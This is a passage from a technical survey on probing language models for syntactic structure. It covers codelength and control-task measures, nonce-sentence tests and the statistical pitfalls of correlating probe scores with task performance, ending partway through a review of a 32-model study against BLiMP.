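By the last block, the probes predict equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test might show no difference between the networks. Network B has a much longer code because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy. The online code length summarizes in one number the kind of results Zhang and Bowman got by varying the amount of training data.

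Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. The table shows the results for the first of those layers.

| Labels | Accuracy, trained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Codelength, trained (kilobits) | Codelength, random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Types of dependency link | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
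| Types of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |

On parts of speech, the accuracies are only 2.1 points apart, while the random network's code is 53% longer. Part of this contrast comes from comparing accuracies rather than error rates. The error rates are 2.2% and 4.3%, so the probe on the random network makes almost twice as many mistakes.

Codelength has a clearer advantage over accuracy when a probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags. On ELMo's embedding layer, which has no information about context, a probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random labels. The random labels depend only on the word, while some real tags also depend on the sentence. The codelength was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random labels, so the real tags were still much easier to learn. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on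 the random labels in eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

They also tested a version of the method that counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random labels.

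### The dispute over powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about the label $T$ that the internal states $R$ remove:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

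$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the states, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but a probe's average cross-entropy per label, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never below it, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues argue that "the states encode the structure" and "the probe has learned the task" are a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn a task from information in the states. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

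Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their own definition, a perfect probe would measure a property of the language rather than of the network, as long as the states preserve the whole sentence, which even random layers can do. They conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted.

They also estimated how much context adds by comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For dependency labels, BERT had more information than fastText in all 11 languages they tested. The largest gain, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty about the label. There, fastText leaves 1.00 of the original 4.48 bits and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText leaves. For parts of speech, the estimates were slightly higher for fastText in six languages, which is impossible in theory because BERT's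 states also identify the word. With limited data, even the best of 50 probes could not extract all the information, so the estimates also partly measure how easy it is to extract.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by showing that a probe's loss can be low either because the states contain a lot of information or because the probe fits the data closely. They also argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to a control that Pimentel and colleagues proposed, which removes information from the states instead of randomising the labels. Their experiments support this near-equivalence only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlations between the two criteria were between 0.09 and 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the correlations between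 accuracy-based and loss-based measures of the same criterion were similar, but those were also below 0.2.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. Its method, which prompts the model instead of adding a classifier, scored 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective. A random label depends only on the word's identity, which the model's states encode, so a high control score can't come from the probe alone.

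*Pareto Probing* (2020) reports the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, which avoids picking a single probe. It also recommends harder tasks, such as full dependency parsing, where contextual states clearly outperform fixed word vectors.

Ease of extraction seems more promising than the amount of information for explaining performance. If a good model and an untrained one both preserve all the information in a sentence, the amount of information can't explain why the good model does better.

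### Cues from word meaning

A probe might also find a parse tree partly from meaning. The words *dog*, *chases* and *cat*, for example, make it easy to guess which words in a sentence belong together. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense words like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took sentences from a treebank, a collection of sentences with human-annotated parse trees, and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had matching endings. *The dog chases a cat* might become *The blorp frinks a snupe*, with the same tree. They trained probes on representations of ordinary sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and tested them on both the original and the nonsense sentences.

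Maudslay and Cotterell tested probes on nonsense sentences, and every probe did worse on them than on ordinary ones. They scored Hewitt and Manning's structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour. Another kind of probe, which learns to produce the right tree instead of the right distances, lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points, but on BERT it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline using fixed word vectors and word positions.

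The drop shows that these probes rely on more than syntax, but not how much syntax the models encode. Invented words are unfamiliar to the models as well as meaningless, and the probes had seen none in training. Maudslay and Cotterell say that the probes may be at fault, and that a fair test would also train them on nonsense sentences. The researchers had too few invented words to do this.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, used real words instead. In Arabic, English, French, German and Russian sentences, they replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical context. Annotators checked three of the languages and judged 73% to 87% of the sentences grammatical. Probe scores fell again, more for GPT-style models than for BERT-style ones, but most of the performance remained. The two studies used different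 models and probes, so their results are hard to compare directly. Still, the smaller loss with familiar words suggests that missing meaning only partly explains the drop on invented ones.

### Test items that the probe has already seen

In edge probing, a probe reads the states for a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases and predicts a label. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that many test items in the 17 datasets they studied also appear in the training data. A simple look-up heuristic covered 97.1% of the test words in the Penn Treebank, a standard part-of-speech dataset, and 62.2% of the word pairs in a dataset of dependency types.

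Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that a memorisation heuristic could solve and tested the probes on the rest. On the Penn Treebank, the accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer fell from about 97% to 84.3% on BERT, and from about 83% to 48.8% on a randomly initialised BERT. The gap between the two grew from 14 points to 35. They conclude that, with large datasets, filtering may make description-length probes unnecessary. However, their filter makes the random network look especially weak because it removes the items that memorisation gets right, and the remaining 3% of the test words are an unusual sample of English.

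Filtering had much less effect on the task closest to parsing, in which the probe decides whether a dependency link joins two words. On filtered Penn Treebank pairs, a linear probe scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the random version. The probe read the average of the two words' vectors, which probably limited it, because it could only add up a score for each word and not test how well the two fitted together. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% and 80.1%.

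### Distance and depth

A single score for a whole treebank also doesn't show which links a probe finds. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and checked the true links one by one. Accuracy fell as the two words got further apart and as the link lay deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probes did about as well as raw distances between the models' vectors, which need no probe training. Word predictability made little difference, which fits the finding by Arps and colleagues that probes keep most of their accuracy on improbable sentences.

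Long links are often deep as well, so Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences to vary length and depth separately. In sentences like *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. When a second noun was added near the verb, as in *The keys to the cabinet are big*, the probe often linked the verb to both nouns. For these sentences, wrong parses outnumbered correct ones.

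Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which may bias the probes towards short links. Diego-Simón and colleagues also consider that the models might encode syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or fail to encode some of it. Whatever the cause, a probe can have a good average UUAS and still miss the long subject–verb links that researchers often use to test a model's grammar.

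### What the controls leave open

These controls help researchers judge whether a probe score reflects the network, the probe or the test sentences. Researchers must still choose which score to compare with performance, and the choice can change the result. On part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's second layer has higher linear-probe selectivity than its first, at 31.4 against 26.0. But the first layer scores better on codelength, at 96 kilobits against 115, and on accuracy. Neither Hewitt and Liang nor Voita and Titov tested which measure best predicts how well a model does on another task.

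A probe's errors may not match the model's. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probes had more trouble linking a verb to its subject when a noun in between had the same number as the subject (both singular or both plural). They cite earlier studies in which such nouns made language models more confident about the verb's form. The two results are compatible because both nouns require the same verb form, so a model could link the verb to the wrong noun, as the probe does, and still pass a test of grammatical agreement.

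## What a correlation between probe scores and task scores can establish

The simplest way to relate a probe score to task performance is to collect both scores for several models and check whether they rise and fall together. The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely the points fit a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and its square is the share of the variance in one score that a linear fit on the other accounts for. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of raw scores. Neither shows why the two scores move together, and a high correlation can easily arise by chance in a small set of related models.

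### What each data point stands for

The data points need not be models, and changing them changes the question.

| Each data point is | The correlation tells us whether | A likely confounder |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Models with higher probe scores do better on the task | Size, training data |
| A layer of one model | Layers where the property is easier to decode give better features for the task | Depth in the network |
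| A training checkpoint | Both scores improve at the same stage of training | Amount of training |
| A sentence | The model succeeds more often on sentences that the probe parses well | Sentence length, rare words |
| A grammatical property | The model is best at the properties that probes decode best | How common each property is in text |

These correlations can differ. A large model may beat a small one on both scores even if neither model is more likely to get a sentence right when the probe parses it correctly. Inferring one correlation from the other is called the ecological fallacy.

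*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) examines whether step-by-step reasoning is *necessary* for good performance. Across random samples of 64 to 128 examples, all given to LLaMA, two probe scores for this reasoning correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.27 and 0.71. The second correlation shows that LLaMA tended to do better on samples where that probe score was higher, which would also happen if some samples had easier problems.

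Results from one language may not carry over to another. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) compared sentence encoders separately in each language. In every language except English, encoders that scored higher on subject–verb agreement also did better at classifying sentiment and questions.

### Different causes, same correlation

Suppose probe scores and task scores correlate at 0.57 across a set of models. At least three explanations would give the same scatter plot, so the correlation alone can't establish which is right. The models may use the syntax that the probe finds, so that better encoding causes better performance. Larger models, or models with more training data, may do better on both measures without any direct link between the two. Or learning the task may improve the encoding. If researchers probe the models after fine-tuning them on a task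 where attending to syntax helps, the models that learned the task best may have come to encode more syntax in the process.

Conneau and colleagues computed rank correlations between their ten probing tasks and a range of downstream tasks, using more than 40 sentence encoders. The probe for sentence length correlated negatively with most of the downstream tasks. It is more plausible that the training objective affects both scores than that knowing a sentence's length does harm. Autoencoders, which have to reproduce their input, encoded length almost perfectly (99.1% for one architecture). The same architecture scored only 71.7% on the length probe after training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was the best training objective for the downstream tasks.

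Model size is the confounder that researchers worry about most, and it is related to both probe scores and task scores. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters (weights). They trained each probe on one set of BLiMP sentences, tested it on another, and counted how often probes clearly beat versions trained on shuffled labels. Size accounted for 59.0% of the variance in this success rate when the probes read the last token of the sentence. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that the logarithm of model size explains about 50% of the variance in task scores for linguistic competence.

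These two studies used different models and tests. But if both figures held in a single sample, and size were the only link between probe score and task score, the two scores would still correlate at $\sqrt{0.59 \times 0.50} \approx 0.54$.

### Controlling for size

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related among models of the same size. With $x$ for the probe score, $y$ for the task score and $z$ for size (usually its logarithm), the formula is

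$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that size would produce by itself. The denominator rescales the result to allow for the variance that size has already explained. Take the hypothetical correlation of 0.57, and suppose that size correlates at 0.8 with the probe score and 0.7 with the task score:

$$\frac{0.57 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.51}} = \frac{0.01}{0.43} \approx 0.02$$

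Controlling for model size leaves almost no correlation between probe scores and task scores. If size correlated with the probe score at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.26. The result therefore depends heavily on correlations that researchers may have estimated from a few dozen models.

A drop of this size can happen with real benchmarks. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 13 document-reading tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 after controlling for each model's overall quality, although tasks that call on similar abilities remained correlated. But controlling for overall quality is a harsher test than controlling for size. If quality is measured as the average of the same tasks, a model that is above its own average on some tasks must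 be below it on others, which lowers the remaining correlations.

A similar problem arises if researchers control for perplexity when they study syntax. Better syntactic knowledge may improve a model's word prediction, so the control could remove part of the effect being studied. Controlling for model size doesn't have this problem, because a model's syntactic knowledge can't change its number of parameters.

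But parameter count doesn't capture everything that makes one model better than another. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B are close in size, yet the Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or word pieces) and the OPT models on 180 billion, a 200-fold difference. How the parameters are arranged also matters. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, fine-tuned variants of T5, an encoder–decoder model, to rewrite sentences, for example by turning statements into questions, and tested whether the models followed grammatical structure or just word order. Accuracy rose about five times as steeply with parameter count when the extra parameters came from more layers as when they came from longer vectors. If depth also improves probe scores, it could produce a correlation between probe and task scores that remains after controlling for size.

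### Pooling families of models

Researchers often combine several families of models, each of which has its own architecture, tokeniser and training data. In this invented example, two families have three models each:

| | Probe scores | Task scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 | −1 |
| Family B | 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 | −1 |
| All six models | | | 0.95 |

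Within each family, the model with the higher probe score always does worse on the task. The pooled correlation is strongly positive because family A scores about 0.2 higher than family B on both the probe and the task, and that gap is much larger than the differences within either family. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that correlations reversed when they pooled groups of image-recognition networks. They studied alpha, a number computed from a network's weights that is meant to indicate how well the network will do on new images. In one collection of 54 networks, alpha fell as test accuracy rose within every group of networks with the same number of layers, but rose with accuracy when the groups were pooled. A second measure, based on the size of the weights, rose with accuracy within groups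 and fell when they were pooled. Both kinds of trend are valid, but the pooled trend mostly reflects differences in depth, while the trends within groups reflect differences in training settings at a fixed depth. Someone who wants to know whether improving a model's encoding of syntax would improve that model needs something closer to the comparison within groups.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann checked for this in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a study of 21 models from five families. They compared four measures of how far a model's internal states are shared across languages, and tested whether each one predicts how well a model performs in other languages after fine-tuning in English. They controlled for model size and also ran permutation tests, which shuffle the task scores at random 10,000 times and count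 how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. One version shuffles scores across all the models, and the other only within each family.

There are 720 ways to assign the six task scores to the six invented models, and 36 of them give a correlation at least as high as the real one, 0.95. Shuffling the scores across all six models therefore gives a p-value of 0.05. These 36 are exactly the arrangements that keep every score within its own family. The second version shuffles only within families, so every shuffle gives a correlation of at least 0.95, and the p-value is 1. The data contain no evidence of a positive relationship beyond the gap between the two families.

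In the real study, one measure passed all the checks, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It is based on whether the nearest neighbours of a token's internal state include tokens from other languages. Another measure, based on how similarly individual neurons respond to translated sentences, also correlated with performance, but Holmström and colleagues found that this relationship depended on differences between families. Someone who computed only the pooled correlation could have recommended both measures.

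Comparing models within a family doesn't remove the effect of size, and it leaves few data points. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports correlations within families because pooling families mixes up size with training data, tokeniser and architecture. Among six Qwen2.5 models, similarity to brain activity correlated at 0.89 with size and at 0.74 with scores on a creativity test. With only six models, the correlation of 0.74 was not significant (p = 0.09). Four of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and the other two have 32 and 72 billion, so the two largest strongly influence the correlation with size.

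### Related models are not independent

The usual significance tests assume that data points are independent. Four sizes of the same model, trained on the same text in the same way, provide less information than four unrelated models would. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, warns that treating related models as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. Its regressions give each model family its own baseline accuracy and its own rate of improvement with size.

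The effect can be large. Suppose that 32 models form eight families of four, and that any two models in a family correlate at 0.8 on the probe score and at 0.8 on the task score. For testing whether the two scores are related, the 32 models are then worth only about 11 independent ones:

$$\frac{32}{1 + 3 \times 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 11$$

A correlation across 32 independent models has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and one across 11 has to reach about 0.60. The 32 models Agarwal and colleagues used may not be independent, because they include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. Among the models Gabburo and colleagues tested, family accounted for more of the variation in scores than parameter count did.

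Family labels don't capture every relationship. Linguists have the same problem when comparing languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that giving each language family its own baseline ignores the branches within it and assumes that all families are equally close-knit. Many linguists now use full family trees. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses methods from genetics to build such trees for language models from the text they generate, and the trees largely match the known model families.

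### An untrained model as a data point

Researchers who have already probed an untrained network as a baseline may be tempted to include it in the correlation. One such point can create a correlation out of nothing. Take five trained models with these scores:

| Model | Probe score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Trained 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Trained 3 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Trained 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
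| Trained 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correlation among the five trained models is exactly 0, but adding the untrained model raises it to 0.99. The trained models form a tight cluster and the untrained one is far away, so the best-fitting line joins the two. We can conclude only that training raises both scores, which few people doubt. The probe score still doesn't help predict which trained model will do best.

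Using ranks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Spearman correlation is 0 for the trained models and 0.48 for all six. Conneau and colleagues also included untrained encoders, but their results are much less vulnerable to this problem because they used ranks and more than 40 encoders, and some of the untrained ones scored well. A badly undertrained or very small model can have the same effect as an untrained one. The smallest model in Li and Kim's study had a probe success rate of 7.8%, compared with 94.4% for the best. It is safer to report the correlation among trained models by itself and keep the untrained network as a separate baseline.

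### Narrow ranges, few models and many tests

Leaving out weak models narrows the range of scores, which shrinks correlations. Suppose that probe and task scores correlate at 0.7 across a broad collection of models, and a researcher picks a subset whose probe scores are only half as spread out. If the underlying relationship is the same, the expected correlation in the subset is about 0.44. When nearly every model gets full marks, the scores have almost no variation to correlate. When Mueller and Linzen compared syntactic accuracy with downstream performance, they left out the task of picking the right noun when turning active sentences into passive ones, because most of the models they tested scored 100% on it.

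The fewer models a study includes, the stronger a correlation must be for the study to be likely to detect it. The second column below gives the smallest correlation that reaches p = 0.05 in a two-sided test. The third gives the true correlation needed for an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power).

| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation needed for 80% power |
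|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

A study of 32 models would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.35 about half the time. Mueller and Linzen found a rank correlation of 0.57 between syntactic accuracy and average scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, but it was not significant at the 0.05 level. They note that with as few models as they had, only strong correlations could be significant. Significant correlations from small studies can also be overestimates. With ten models, an observed correlation must be at least 0.63 to be significant, even if the true correlation is 0.3.

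Testing many pairs of scores can produce false positives. With 20 independent tests and no real relationships, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with 300 sentences from film reviews, given to a randomly initialised BERT. For each layer, the paper correlates the main directions of variation in the internal states with whether the review was favourable. Several correlations have p-values below 0.05, even though the network was untrained.

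Corrections for multiple tests make the significance threshold stricter. Agarwal and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method for BLiMP's 13 phenomena, which first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/13, or about 0.004. With 32 models, a correlation must be about 0.50 to meet that threshold. Holmström and colleagues ran 20 tests (four measures on five tasks) and used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. Either correction makes a real but moderate correlation harder to detect, so a study needs more models if it splits its data by phenomenon.

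### What a missing correlation leaves open

If the measured correlation across 32 independent models is exactly 0, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.35. This rules out a strong linear relationship across models like these, but not a modest one. Measurement error also weakens correlations. If 70% of the variance in each score is real and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42.

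The correlation could be precisely estimated at zero even if the models use the property, because they may all encode it well enough for the task. Confounders can also hide a relationship. If one model family encodes syntax in a form that suits the probe but was trained on poor data, its high probe scores and low task scores could cancel out a positive correlation within families when all the models are pooled.

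Probe scores also may not vary with how much a model needs a property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that did or did not require tense, subject number or object number. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, probes found each property about equally well whether or not the task required it. Two models with the same probe score could therefore differ in their use of the property.

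Good results can also correlate weakly with each other. *Probing Across Time* (2021) follows a RoBERTa model through pre-training, during which many scores rise together. The model did very well on BLiMP's ellipsis pairs, but those scores correlated only weakly with its other good results. The paper cautions against reading a low correlation as failure.

### Prediction and choosing what to test

A probe score can be useful for prediction despite these problems. Someone choosing between models may only want to know which will do best after fine-tuning, without having to fine-tune them all. The probe score can help whether it is informative because models use syntax or because both scores reflect model size, as long as the new models resemble those used to measure the correlation.

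*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) uses linear regression to predict a model's score after fine-tuning from its accuracy on one probing task at 12 layers. On five of the six fine-tuning tasks, including acceptability judgements and sentiment, every probing task reduced the prediction error compared with a baseline. On the sixth, textual entailment, probes for counting tasks did not help. Some of this success may come from differences in probing accuracy between model families. On a task about duplicate questions, RoBERTa and deliberately corrupted versions of it scored above 90%, while most other models scored around 80%, so any probe whose accuracy separates the RoBERTa models from the rest will predict these scores well. A good test would leave whole families out when fitting the regression and then predict their scores.

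*PhyloLM* shows that benchmark scores can be predicted without being explained. It predicts them from how closely models are related, without measuring any model's linguistic knowledge. If a probe score predicts benchmark scores no better than model family and size do, it adds nothing to the prediction.

A correlation can also help researchers decide which experiment to run first. In the study of LLaMA's reasoning, the encoding whose probe score correlated at 0.71 with accuracy is a more promising target for intervention than the one whose score correlated at 0.27. *Dead Salmons* exempts such exploratory work from its demands for formal testing, because the aim is to generate hypotheses. Since the correlation that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it, researchers then have to test the hypothesis on new data or by changing the encoding directly.

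## The 32-model test of syntactic probes against grammatical judgements

Agarwal and colleagues, in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with higher scores on syntactic probes also do better on minimal pairs. They trained probes on 32 models and found almost no relationship between the probes' attachment scores and the models' accuracy on BLiMP. Their data make a strong link between the two unlikely, but don't rule out a moderate one. Research from 2026 on a different kind of probe raises doubts about whether either score measures a model's knowledge of grammar well.

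### Models, probes and layers

The sample consists of 21 GPT-style models, seven BERT-style models and four sizes of T5, with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. It doesn't include BERT itself, the subject of much earlier probing. None of the 32 models listed in the appendix is untrained. The study therefore can't show how much of a probe's score comes from training, but it also avoids the spurious correlation that one untrained model can create.

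Agarwal and colleagues trained their probes on 39,831 sentences from the Penn Treebank. The target trees came from an automatic parser, Stanza, so the probes learned to reproduce its mistakes too. One probe was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which projected the internal states to 256 dimensions. Another, the orthogonal structural probe, can only rotate the internal states and then rescale each dimension, which makes it less prone to memorising the training trees. Both are scored by UUAS. The head-word probe picks the word that each word depends on. Its score is the share of words it gets right, which, unlike UUAS, takes the direction of each link into account.

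Before training the probes, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's embedding from its vector at every layer:

$$h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} - h_i^{0}$$

Here $h_i^0$ is the vector for word $i$ before the first layer, and $h_i^\ell$ is its vector at layer $\ell$. The subtraction was meant to reduce the influence of word meaning. In most of these models each layer adds something to the vector it receives, so subtracting $h_i^0$ leaves roughly what the layers have added. Using the embedding layer as a baseline serves a similar purpose.

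They trained a structural probe and a head-word probe on every layer and kept the layer with the best score on the Penn Treebank's test sentences. For most models, this layer was in the first half of the network. To save compute, they trained the orthogonal probe only on the structural probe's best layer. The selected probes then parsed the grammatical sentence of each BLiMP pair, which gave every model an average attachment score $x$ to set against its accuracy $y$ on the pairs:

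$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the predicted change in accuracy for each one-unit increase in attachment score, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between a model's actual accuracy and the accuracy the line predicts.

### The control probe

Some models may have better internal states than others, which could raise both scores. To measure this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a fourth probe as a control, on a task that involves word meaning but no sentence structure. GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with, so words with related meanings have similar vectors. The control probe takes two words from a sentence and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors. In *The baker sold the chef an oven*, it should place *baker* closer to *chef* than to *oven*. It only compares words with the same part-of-speech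 tag, so it can't do well by merely separating nouns from verbs. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances.

Agarwal and colleagues used this control to compare models, whereas Hewitt and Liang used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. If the control probe predicted BLiMP accuracy as well as the syntactic probes did, the syntactic probes' predictive success might have little to do with syntax.

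They checked that the control probe ignores context by having GPT-4o write ten varied sentences for each of 500 words. In many models, a word's vector varied a lot between sentences in the original internal states, but hardly at all after the probe's projection. A projection that shrinks all vectors would also reduce this variation, so comparing the variation within each word with the variation between words would be a more convincing check.

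The control probe is also a narrow measure of quality. Agarwal and colleagues describe subtracting the model's word embeddings as part of the set-up for all four probes, so the control probe apparently has to recover word meanings without those embeddings. A model could do badly at this and still have excellent internal states. The regressions don't include model size or the amount of training data, so the control probe is their only adjustment for differences in general quality.

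### Results for BLiMP as a whole

The table shows how well each probe's score predicts average BLiMP accuracy. The control probe appears twice because Agarwal and colleagues trained it once on the best layers for the structural probe and once on those for the head-word probe. The last two columns can be calculated from the adjusted R² and the number of models.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² | Implied correlation | 95% interval |
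|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.57 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | 0.00 | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| Control (structural probe's layers) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.55 |
| Control (head-word probe's layers) | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

Adjusted R² is the share of variance in accuracy that the regression accounts for, minus a correction for chance fit that can make it negative. For the structural probe, undoing the correction gives $R^2 = 1 - (1 - 0.049) \times 30/31 = 0.080$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. If one model's UUAS is ten points higher than another's, the regression predicts that its BLiMP accuracy will be only 1.3 points higher.

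None of the syntactic probes significantly predicts accuracy. The only significant result is for one of the control probes, which doesn't test for sentence structure. With five tests in the table, its p-value of 0.031 isn't strong evidence, but the results give no reason to think that the syntactic probes predict accuracy better than the controls. Adding the control to the structural probe's regression lowers the slope from 0.133 to 0.109 and doesn't significantly improve the fit.

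These data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 between UUAS and accuracy. The intervals in the table also assume that the 32 models are independent. If similarities within model families made them equivalent to only 11 independent models, as in the earlier example, the structural probe's interval would widen to between −0.38 and 0.75. Most of the models also have fairly similar scores, with a UUAS between 65% and 80% and an accuracy between 78% and 86%, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations.

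### Results for each grammatical phenomenon

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the regressions for each of the 13 phenomena, correcting the p-values for 13 tests. The only phenomenon for which any syntactic probe significantly predicted accuracy was anaphor agreement, which covers pairs like *The cats licked themselves* and *The cats licked itself*. The structural and orthogonal probes were significant predictors, but the head-word probe was not.

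The table gives the structural probe's results for seven phenomena. The correlations and uncorrected p-values follow from the published figures.

| Phenomenon | Slope | Implied correlation | Uncorrected p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Ellipsis | −0.421 | −0.46 | 0.009 | 0.106 |
| Binding | 0.398 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.106 |
| Negative polarity items (words like *ever*) | 0.408 | 0.44 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
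| S-selection (which nouns suit a verb) | −0.249 | −0.39 | 0.027 | 0.242 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.108 | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | −0.028 | about 0 | about 0.9 | 1.0 |

The five strongest correlations are moderate, and each would have been significant if Agarwal and colleagues had tested only that phenomenon. But two of the five are negative, and across all 13 phenomena, seven slopes are positive and six are negative. Encoding parse trees better seems unlikely to make a model worse at ellipsis. Differences between model families seem a more likely explanation, and they could also explain some of the positive correlations.

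The lack of a positive relationship for subject–verb agreement and filler–gap dependencies is more informative. In a filler–gap dependency, a word such as *who* stands in for something missing later in the sentence. Both phenomena require the model to connect words that may be far apart. Parse trees represent these connections, so one would expect better trees to help here if they helped anywhere.

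Agarwal and colleagues are wary of the anaphor result because the control probe also had an isolated success. On the structural probe's layers, it significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms (p = 0.009), which include errors like *broken* for *broke*. They warn that a non-syntactic probe can correlate with accuracy on a syntactic benchmark by coincidence. However, irregular forms depend largely on knowledge of individual words, so a probe for word meaning might be truly related to them. The control also doesn't explain the anaphor result. When Agarwal and colleagues added it to that regression, the structural probe's slope barely changed, from 0.165 to 0.168, and remained significant.

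A better reason for caution is that all the models score between about 93% and 100% on anaphor agreement, so the correlation depends on differences of a few points near the ceiling. An earlier version of the paper also notes that Agarwal and colleagues ran so many tests that the result could be a statistical accident even after correction.

### Single links and single sentences

Most of the links in a tree are irrelevant to the error in a minimal pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at one link at a time in four difficult sets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on filler–gap dependencies. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the critical link joins *prints* to *aggravate*. A model that misses this link might score *aggravates* higher, because it agrees with *vase*.

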